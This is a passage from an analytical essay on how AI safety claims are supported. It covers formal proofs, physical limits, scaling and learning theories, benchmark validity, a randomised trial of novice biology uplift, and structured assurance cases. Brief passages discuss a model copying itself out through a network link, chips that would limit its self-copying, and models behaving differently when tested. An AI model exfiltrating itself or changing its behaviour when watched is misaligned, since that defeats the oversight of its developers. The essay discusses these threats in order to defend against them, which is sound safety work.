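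Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how well anyone can know these inputs. Intel, Mobileye's owner, supported the study and employed one of the researchers. The researchers found many sources of uncertainty. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres. The car behind may have brakes that are overheated or wet from a puddle. A car in a tight bend uses some of its tyres' grip to turn, leaving less for braking. Average friction over a kilometre of road isn't much help, because the front car may brake on a cleared strip while the follower's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice.

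For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the calculated safe following distance ranges from 1.4 m, when the follower has excellent brakes and the car ahead has poor ones, to 727 m, when the follower is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave 727 m even on a dry summer road, and hardly anyone would want to use it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off. Without an assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat the front car as already stationary, which raises the safe distance in the worked example to 65 m. They want regulators to choose the values. That would make B partly a decision about tolerable risk, since a lower value keeps traffic moving but doesn't cover the cars with the best brakes.

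Engineers have since standardised some of the assumptions. *WG*, the web page of the automated driving working group at the engineering association IEEE, describes a 2022 standard listing the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

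Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a dry, flat road at 54 to 56 mph, or a hill with patches of ice. The inputs have firm limits within each region, so RSS can give a proof there. The car could still pick the wrong region, because it has to infer the region from weather, maps and its own sensors. The researchers admit that this uncertainty remains, but their method separates it from what engineers have proved.

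Strauss and Mitsch also found a case that the original formula misses. If the rear car in the worked example has the better brakes, 8 m/s² against 4, the formula gives a negative number and so treats a gap of zero as safe. But the rear car gains 0.75 m on the front car during its response time and another 1.1 m before its better brakes match the speeds, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 m. The formula misses this because it compares only where the cars stop, and with a smaller gap they would collide before then. The original proof mentions in passing that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the stated result omits that condition. Strauss and Mitsch make it an explicit precondition. This is a good argument for machine-checked proofs even when the physics is school mechanics.

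RSS is still in use. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that hand some of their driving functions to outside computing services. In the paper's worked example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3.2 m to the safe distance.

### Whether fundamental physics can replace measurement

Dickson's critique of mathematical guarantees objected that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to use. In response, Steve Omohundro, Oliver Habryka and Steven Byrnes argued about whether a proof could start from laws of nature. Nobody calculates a tyre's grip from the properties of atoms, for example, but if someone could, a proof might start from those laws instead of a table of friction measurements.

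Omohundro replied that fundamental physics does have one. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. They cover energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than 10. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has its own formal models, which experiments and arguments connect to the fundamental laws, and that people are already writing some of these models into proof assistants.

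Habryka offered to bet that at least one everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. His more practical objection was that even if the theory is complete, nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from it. Each field instead uses its own approximations, chooses them with the help of measurements, and overbuilds so that the effects it can't model don't matter. For example, he thinks a highly educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen an experiment on ice would have no idea how water freezes under pressure, and would not predict forms such as Ice VII.

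Byrnes, who has worked on molecular simulation, defended Omohundro on a narrower point. He thinks a magically powerful computer, given only the Standard Model and no adjustable numbers, would calculate water's freezing point correctly. He argues that the weak force matters only for certain radioactive decays, and that gravity is far too weak to affect how water molecules bind. Quarks and gluons form nuclei, which leaves nuclei, electrons and light. Quantum electrodynamics describes how these interact, and two very different ways of measuring its central constant agree to about one part in 10⁸. Any unknown effect strong enough to change how water freezes would probably have shown up in such experiments. Byrnes also said that physicists know what they leave out each time they simplify.

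Byrnes's case about the laws is convincing, but Habryka is right that a safety proof needs a derivation people can carry out. One widely used approximation of electron behaviour puts the melting point of ice at about 417 K, 144 degrees too high. Better approximations come much closer, but researchers know that partly because they can compare the results with real ice. A sound overapproximation would need a guaranteed limit on the error at every step from electrons to tyres. Byrnes said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

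Omohundro had another argument that doesn't depend on simulation. Conservation of energy limits how a system can behave, however long it runs. For example, a 1 kg weight on a spring of stiffness 100 N/m, passing its resting point at 1 m/s, has 0.5 J of energy. It can never move more than 0.1 m from that point, because stretching or compressing the spring further would take more energy than the weight has. This limit assumes that nothing pushes the weight and that the spring keeps its stiffness, and those assumptions again have to be checked by measurement.

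Another participant asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was concerned with infrastructure, meaning software, cryptography and hardware that an AI system couldn't break. He also hopes that provably secure chips could limit how much computation an AI system gets and whether it can copy itself. That would use physics to restrict the system without anyone having to predict what it will decide.

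### Young's case for physical limits

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Robin Young, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for physical limits. Young argues that an AI system can't fully check its own understanding of its rules, and that the rules can't fully capture what people mean by harm. Young concludes that hardware should limit what the system can do if its software fails.

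The argument about self-checking comes from Young's *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025). Suppose an AI system has to be helpful, honest and protective of privacy, and each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" might mean avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" might mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Two pairs of these meanings conflict. A system that does whatever users ask needs to record the conversation, and one that corrects misconceptions has to put users' interests ahead of their requests. Five of the eight possible combinations avoid both conflicts.

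With n words there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 words. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete. Checking a proposed combination is easy, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds one that satisfies the constraints, and most experts believe that none exists. The proof translates any instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem already known to be NP-complete, into a question about the meanings of words, so a fast method for Young's problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

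Young goes too far in concluding that an AI system that answers quickly can't be checking its rules completely. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and programs for this kind of problem often solve practical cases with many thousands of variables. Young's own example is easy because each constraint links only two words, and computers can handle any number of such constraints efficiently. The hard cases need constraints that link three or more words. Rule writers can try to avoid those, much as Omohundro wants engineers to design software that is easy to verify.

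The theorem also doesn't fully address the worry behind it, because a system can find a consistent reading of its rules that isn't the one its designers intended. If the designers intended one of the five consistent readings in the example, the other four are wrong, and more computing power wouldn't reveal which one they meant.

In Young's *What is Harm?* (2025), the argument turns to the specification itself. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and I what the specification implies about it. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, in bits, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's result is that

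I(O;I) < H(O).

Suppose harmful and harmless outcomes are equally common, so that H(O) is 1 bit, and the specification classifies 90% of each correctly. The specification then provides about 0.53 bits of information about whether an outcome is harmful. Young proposes measuring alignment by the ratio of these two quantities, but estimating the entropy of "harm" would require large studies of how much people disagree about difficult cases.

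Information theory guarantees only that I(O;I) is no greater than H(O), and the two can be equal. A camera that records a coin toss captures the whole bit, even though the coin is external to the camera. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that harm is external to any specification in a way that always leaves some ambiguity. That assumption is plausible for a word people have argued over for centuries, but it is philosophical, and the mathematics adds little to it.

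An incomplete specification can also be safe. A rule that stops a robot whenever anyone is within 2 m contains very little information about what harm is, yet it prevents most collisions. The missing information matters when a system must also be useful, and matters more when the system is good at getting what its specification rewards. The main theorem of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets a minimum on the information a reward function must carry about people's true preferences for its pursuit to meet a given safety threshold. The minimum depends partly on how reliably a fully informed agent could bring each outcome about. But the theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that knows one poisoning is bad can't infer anything about the next. In reality, similar outcomes tend to have similar values, and a short rule can cover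 many of them.

### What a limit on force can and cannot prevent

Software sometimes fails, and that is reason enough for hardware limits, without either theorem. Young compares such a limit to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever the software is doing.

Consider a robot arm with a moving mass m that hits a person at speed v. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, all the arm's energy of motion goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

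F = v√(mk).

For a 5 kg arm at 1 m/s and a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the peak force is 500 N. If the designer puts a soft spring in the arm and the overall stiffness falls to 5,000 N/m, the peak is 158 N. A weak motor or a slipping clutch can limit any further push. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) lists such springs, called series elastic actuators, among the ways to make robots safer around people. The calculation holds for every program the robot could run, as long as something outside the program keeps the speed below 1 m/s.

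A fuse has no software to attack, but many limits on a robot's speed depend on a sensor and a chip. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, covers weaknesses in sensors, chips and actuators, and attacks that combine hardware with software. Limits on force also don't prevent harms that require little force. A robot that stays within its force limit can still hand a patient the wrong pills, and one that is lifting a patient can do harm by going limp.

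A chatbot produces text and exerts no force, so the harm from instructions for making a weapon comes from what a reader does with them. Limiting the connection speed wouldn't help much. At 250 words a minute, about the pace at which people read, 1,500 words of dangerous instructions would still arrive in six minutes, and helpful answers would be slowed just as much.

Physical limits help when the harm requires moving a lot of data. Suppose a company's model takes up a terabyte and the only connection out of the building carries a megabyte per second. A thief, or the model itself, would need more than eleven days to copy it out, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works because a stolen copy has to be nearly complete to be useful, but it doesn't prevent harms that require little data, such as dangerous advice that fits in a paragraph.

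### Theories of learning in the language of physics

Limiting informational harm would require predicting what a network will produce. Several theories use methods from physics to predict how networks learn or fail, and the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

Scaling laws have passed the most demanding tests. In 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted laws that favoured using most of any extra computing power for larger networks. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted new laws, which implied that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. They predicted that a model a quarter the size of their 280-billion-parameter Gopher, trained on more than four times as much text, would perform better for the same amount of computation. They trained this model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. The laws were precise enough for an experiment to show that the earlier advice was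 wrong. But scaling laws predict average error, and a model with a lower average error may be more dangerous because it is more capable.

Singular learning theory comes closer to a derivation. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks. In classical statistics, a model with d parameters trained on n examples has an expected excess error of about d/(2n) on new data. Watanabe proved that for Bayesian learning the figure is about λ/n, where the learning coefficient λ can be much smaller than d/2. Suppose a model with parameters a and b predicts a × b × x for an input x, and the right answer is always zero. The model is right whenever a or b is zero. The classical formula gives an excess error of 1/n, but λ is ½, so the actual figure is about half that.

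Researchers have checked methods of estimating λ on simple networks where the exact value is known. In small language models, they found that changes in the estimate coincide with stages of training. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to large models, because developers don't train them by exact Bayesian learning. Some researchers hope to use changes in λ to detect when a network is acquiring a new ability. That would be useful for safety, but λ alone doesn't indicate what the ability is or how often it will cause harm.

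The physicist Neil Johnson's theory deals more directly with bad answers. According to George Washington University's *First Principles*, a brief notice about his work, he "has mapped the exact moment AI can flip from accurate to false". His formula concerns a single attention head, one of the many components a language model uses to weigh the preceding words when choosing the next one. As an answer grows, the head spreads its attention over more words, and the formula gives the point at which a bad continuation overtakes a good one. A tester could check this definite prediction on one head. Commercial models combine large numbers of heads in many layers, so a useful test would have to check whether the formula predicts the tipping point of a complete model on new prompts. Someone would also have to decide beforehand which continuations count as bad.

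*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) is the most ambitious of these theories and the furthest from a safety claim. Fagan starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J of heat at room temperature. He extends the principle from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. He defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. His definition of consciousness is purely operational: the work a system supports per unit of information it preserves.

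Landauer's principle has experimental support, but Fagan's measure of intelligence depends on further choices. An analyst has to decide which effects count towards the goal, over what period, and at what scale. Fagan proposes drawing the boundary of the agent wherever it makes the efficiencies highest, but the analyst still has to choose the goal. Two analysts could therefore give the same chatbot different scores without either making a mistake. Fagan also recovers equations of quantum mechanics and gravity under certain hypotheses, which shows that the framework can agree with established physics, but those equations were already known. His paper's new result is that an observer trying to record the complete state of a black hole might collapse along with it at about 2.52 times the black hole's radius. Nobody can test this in the foreseeable future, and it has no bearing on whether a chatbot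 is safe.

Fagan also outlines an approach to AI safety based on limits to entropy production and irreversible information flow. Landauer's principle suggests that such limits would be hard to make useful. Erasing the 8,000 bits in a short message dissipates at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, whether the message explains how to make soup or nerve gas. A limit on energy or entropy would apply equally to both, because they differ in what the words mean to a reader.

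### Telling a derivation from borrowed vocabulary

Words such as "energy", "phase transition" and "equilibrium" can make a safety argument sound more rigorous than it is. One check is to ask what number the theory predicts and what measurement would prove it wrong. RSS, for example, predicts that a gap of 40.4 m is enough to prevent a collision under stated conditions. If two cars meet those conditions and still collide, the theory or its model of motion is wrong. The prediction has to come before the measurement, because a theory with enough adjustable quantities can fit almost any result afterwards.

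Scaling laws pass this check too, even though nobody has derived them from an agreed set of first principles. A derivation must also show how the number follows from the theory's premises, so that a failed prediction means at least one premise is false. To support a safety claim, the number must also be relevant to the harm in question.

Suppose a company says its chatbot has settled into a stable "low-energy state" of good behaviour. The term is only a metaphor unless the company can measure this energy and use it to predict, for example, how many of the next 10,000 attempts to get round the safeguards will succeed. If it predicts at most three and testers then count forty, the theory is wrong, but it did make a testable claim about safety.

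## The case for testing real systems

Empirical validation means supporting a claim about a system by observing the system itself. For example, testers can try attacks on a chatbot and count how many succeed without knowing why its safeguards hold or fail. Defenders of this approach can agree that a good theory would be better, but they point out that nobody has one for large language models. They add that other fields, above all medicine, have made products reasonably safe by testing them before anyone fully understood how they worked.

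### What theory cannot yet predict

Even researchers who expect a theory of deep learning say that little of it exists so far. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, with laws for how networks train. But they call present understanding "primitive" and say that developers found their training methods largely by trial and error and rarely use theory in daily work.

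Simon and colleagues hope the theory will give safety work firmer foundations. But like the scaling laws, it would mainly predict averages and not set limits on the worst case, so much of the testing would still be needed even if the theory succeeded.

Simon and colleagues also note that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that people built aircraft by trial and error before they had a mature theory of flight. These examples are good evidence that useful machines can precede theory, but they are less reassuring about safety, since early boilers often exploded.

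Testing the real system can also expose what a calculation left out. If the delivery robot works in the hospital for a week, it may slide on a mopped floor even though no engineer thought of water. The trial includes the worn tyres, the software bugs and the nurses who park trolleys in front of the sensors, whether or not anybody listed them. But it includes only what happens that week, so if nobody mops, the engineer learns nothing about wet floors.

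### The comparison with medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know how a drug works if the drug is safe and has some effect, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The paper gives the example of metformin, a diabetes treatment whose action is still partly unclear. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that the mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, about 8%, and for 12 of the 424 that the European Medicines Agency approved, about 3%.

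Randomisation lets researchers test whether a drug works without assuming anything about what it does inside the body. They assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison group. On average, the two groups are then alike in age, diet, genes and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause.

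Knowledge of the mechanism still helps. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), two FDA officials announced that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. This evidence can include mechanistic science. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), later draft guidance makes the same standard central to planning for new drugs.

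The comparison with AI is imperfect. Lau and Seifert could classify the mechanism of more than nine in ten new drugs, whereas nobody can explain in similar terms why a language model refuses a request. A drug trial can often measure the outcome that matters in patients who have the disease. A drug is still the same molecule a year later, while AI companies replace their models within months. Patients also don't usually look for ways to make a drug harmful.

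The FDA also asks for more understanding of how a treatment works when a large trial isn't possible. Its draft *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) covers treatments tailored to specific genetic conditions. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that the framework is for diseases so rare that a randomised trial isn't feasible. The developer has to identify a specific abnormality with a clear link to the disease, and the therapy has to act directly on the biological cause. Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe either. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who wants to rule one out should have to explain the mechanism that prevents it, which no developer can yet do. The drug comparison therefore supports relying on tests much more strongly for common harms, such as bad medical advice,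 than for the worst ones.

### From a test score to a safety claim

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot won't enable an untrained person to cause a disease outbreak. It needs five steps to get from a test score to a claim about actual use, and each step can fail.

1. Choose the harm. Here it is an outbreak that a novice could not have caused without the chatbot. The company may have picked the wrong harm, for example if the greater danger is the help that trained biologists get.
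2. Choose a measurable stand-in. Volunteers can't make a weapon, so testers measure something safer, such as answers to biology questions or success at harmless laboratory tasks. The stand-in may not track the harm. Nguyen recounts that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, so a high score on ordinary photographs of cows is partly a score for recognising grass.
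3. Try hard to draw the behaviour out, which testers call elicitation. They switch off filters, improve the prompts, and give the model tools and repeated attempts. A low score may mean only that a determined user would have tried harder, or that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.
4. Set a threshold with a margin, before seeing the result. If the company thinks it would be dangerous for 20% of novices to succeed, it might add safeguards at 10%, to allow for measurement error and better tools. The 20% may have no proven connection to the harm, or the next model may use up the whole margin.
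5. Infer from the score to use. The company argues that because the score is below the threshold, the harm will be rare enough. This fails if real users, their tools or their circumstances differ from those in the test.

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, are weakest at the second step because they measure what a model knows, while the harm depends on what a person can do with the model's help.

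### A randomised trial with 153 novices

A trial by the non-profit Active Site measured that directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks that together simulated the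 work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

The researchers registered this outcome publicly before the participants began, so they couldn't pick a more striking one later. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from, so they couldn't favour either group.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

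The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models didn't help.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In one core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's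 chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

### What the trial changed, and how fast it aged

The result surprised people who knew the subject well. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it in advance, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without language models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the sample is too small to rank the groups with confidence. People often use expert judgement in place of theory or testing, and here it was wrong by a factor of five.

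*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used a different stand-in and got a very different result. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the gap between their results isn't a clean measurement. But a company that had seen only the computer study would have been much more alarmed than one that had seen only the laboratory trial.

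The computer study also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The same may have been true in the laboratory, where 40% of the people with language models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports findings from the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part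 may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had already gone wrong in a step they could do entirely on a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

One of the trial's senior researchers discusses this problem of timing in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out during that time. The researcher proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the cheaper benchmarks that companies run on each model can be trusted. This schedule would suit a model that the company can still restrict after release, but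 not one that anybody can download and keep.

The trial also shows why the threshold needs a margin. Suppose a company had promised to add safeguards if more than 10% of novices with its models could complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 people succeeded, or 5.2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 13%, so the company could not claim to be under its limit.

The last step, from the trial's result to real-world risk, depended on opinion. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before they saw the trial's result and 0.2% afterwards. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the forecasters would put the probability at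 0.7%. The forecasts usefully make this inference explicit, but nobody has measured how success in such a trial relates to outbreaks.

### Tests that do not measure what they name

Critics of testing also complain more generally that many tests don't measure what their names suggest. This is a complaint about construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

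Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A model can fail because it misreads the question or makes an arithmetic error, and it can succeed because it saw similar problems in training. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

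Most benchmarks had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the phenomenon, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five had a definition most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered any evidence that they were valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell a real difference from luck. If one model gets 84% on 200 questions and another gets 80%, chance alone could easily have produced the gap.

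These figures cover academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not AI companies' private tests. They still weaken safety claims, because the terms with contested definitions include "harmlessness". A developer who reports a harmlessness score of 95% has not said which harm is rare or how rare it is.

Defenders of testing reply that the solution is better measurement. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, none of which requires a theory of how networks learn. They include defining the phenomenon precisely, choosing questions that represent the whole range of the task, keeping some questions secret so that models can't train on them, and studying the errors. For example, an exam written for people without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. Testers can fix that by adding questions with harder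 numbers. Many of these methods come from psychology, where researchers used them to measure personality without deriving it from first principles.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. In a latent factor model, each test score is partly due to a hidden ability and partly due to errors specific to that test. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of how strongly each one reflects the ability. Suppose that, across many AI models, three tests of biological skill have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. These correlations fit a single ability that the tests reflect with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This kind of agreement between tests is called convergent validity.

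The tests also need discriminant validity, meaning they should agree less well with tests of other things than with each other. If all three correlated just as closely with a test of French grammar, they would probably be measuring general ability. This is a practical concern because scores on many AI benchmarks rise and fall together across subjects, as the METR post mentions.

Tests can agree with each other and still mislead people about how a system performs in use. By early 2025, according to the same post, AI systems had begun to outperform experts on biology benchmarks, yet novices with access to such systems gained little in the laboratory. The defenders' reply holds up well here, because researchers discovered the discrepancy by running a better test, without a new theory of neural networks. But they have to repeat that test for each generation of models, since they have no theory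 to predict when the old relation between score and skill will stop holding. They can check tests of coding or medical advice against what happens to users, but they can't check tests of outbreak risk this way because there is no record of an outbreak caused with a chatbot's help.

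## The case for a structured argument that combines both

A proof covers a model of a system, and a test covers the cases somebody tried. Many safety engineers think that neither makes a safety claim rigorous until a written argument connects the results to the claim. They call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case or assurance case. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

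Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) compares how engineers assure critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, with how AI companies assure their models.

### Eight steps from environment to argument

They reduce the traditional process to eight steps, which the hospital delivery robot can illustrate.

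1. Describe the environment, including people, other machines and the ways sensors fail. For the robot, this means corridors, wet floors, patients and trolleys.
2. State the system requirements, which are the effects the system should have on its surroundings. The robot has to bring medicines to the right ward. How it does so comes later.
3. Analyse the hazards by searching for circumstances in which the system could do harm. The robot could hit a patient or block a fire exit.
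4. Write the safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. They also call for layers of defence. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they remove or reduce every hazard. A remedy can create a new hazard, so engineers repeat the earlier steps until nothing new turns up. A robot that stops whenever someone is near may stop in a doorway that staff need in an emergency.
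6. Specify how the system will work. The robot gets certain sensors and brakes, and a top speed of 2 m/s.
7. Build the system and verify that the design and the finished machine meet the safety requirements. Engineers may use proofs, tests, reviews or a monitor that checks the system as it runs.
8. Write the assurance case, which argues that the other steps are enough to support the main safety claim. Somebody then decides whether the system may go into service.

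The robot whose specification ignored wet floors would get through step 7, but it should have failed at step 5.

### What aircraft accidents suggest

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification. They trace all these accidents to failures of requirements validation, sometimes along with mistakes in the four steps before it or in the organisations involved. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The industry achieved its verification record with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, and used very little formal proof.

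They can't mean every accident, since pilots and mechanics also make mistakes, and they don't list the cases they have in mind. The finding makes most sense as an expert judgement about the design of flight systems. It also concerns an industry that spends heavily on verification, so AI developers can't assume that verification will be the easy part. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. Nobody understands in detail how a trained network works, which makes steps 6 and 7 difficult. A general-purpose model also makes steps 1 to 5 difficult, because its developer doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave those five steps to the companies that build particular products on the model.

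The world model, safety specification and verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI cover steps 1, 4 and 7. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the other steps may be implicit in it, but they consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case the most difficult and failure-prone, so they want each addressed explicitly. Ammann's programme is funding tools to find hidden assumptions in specifications, which would help with step 5. But if AI accidents follow the same pattern as aircraft accidents, they will come from steps 3 and 5, while making proofs easier to produce will mainly strengthen step 7.

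Bloomfield and Rushby are just as critical of testing. They think that methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, give very low confidence because no theory connects the results to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Their own method for the last step is Assurance 2.0, which they proposed in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. A case is a tree with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom, connected by only five kinds of step. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, and decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim with a closely related one, calculation derives a number from other numbers, and evidence incorporation attaches a test result, analysis or review.

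Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Suppose an engineer argues that the robot stops in time on dry floors and on wet floors, and therefore on every floor in the hospital. This step needs a side-claim that every floor is either dry or wet. Once the engineer writes this down, a reviewer can ask about spilled oil. Deduction moves doubt out of the reasoning and into specific claims that people can examine, though it doesn't remove the doubt.

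Much of the remaining doubt concerns what the evidence means. A measured claim states only what somebody observed, such as "the chatbot refused all 500 dangerous questions". The argument needs a useful claim, such as "the chatbot will refuse dangerous questions from strangers". To get from one to the other, the author has to cite a theory, meaning a worked-out justification for drawing that kind of conclusion from that kind of measurement. Such theories exist for aircraft software but are mostly missing for AI evaluation.

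Assurance 2.0 also asks how strongly the evidence E favours the useful claim C over its opposite. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

Suppose a chatbot with good safeguards would pass the 500-question test 95% of the time, and one with poor safeguards would pass 80% of the time because its developer had trained it on similar questions. The ratio of these pass rates is about 1.2, so a pass should raise a reviewer's belief that the safeguards are good from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose good safeguards would survive a week of attacks by skilled testers 90% of the time, and poor ones 10%. The ratio is 9, so surviving that week should raise the reviewer's belief from 50% to 90%.

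A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of the case. It may rebut a claim, by giving a reason to think the claim is false, or undercut it, by giving a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the claim is that the robot stops in time. Seeing it slide into a wall would rebut the claim, and learning that every trial used new tyres would undercut it. The author must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so later reviewers can see whether somebody has already considered their doubts. The aim is an indefeasible argument, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. No safety case for a large language model is likely to meet that standard soon, so an honest author will list the remaining risks.

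The finished case should give both a rate of dangerous failure and the assessors' confidence in that rate. The two don't always improve together. If a company adds a second filter built by a different team, dangerous answers will probably become much rarer. But the two filters may fail on the same questions, so confidence in any particular rate may hardly rise.

Low confidence can also swamp an impressive rate. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses. If they know nothing about the remaining 5%, they have to allow for a system that fails every time. The probability that it fails in a single use could then be as high as

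0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%.

If they are also 99.9% sure that it fails at most once in a thousand uses, this limit drops to about 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "chain of confidence" for this way of asking how wrong a claim might be.

### A small safety case for a chatbot

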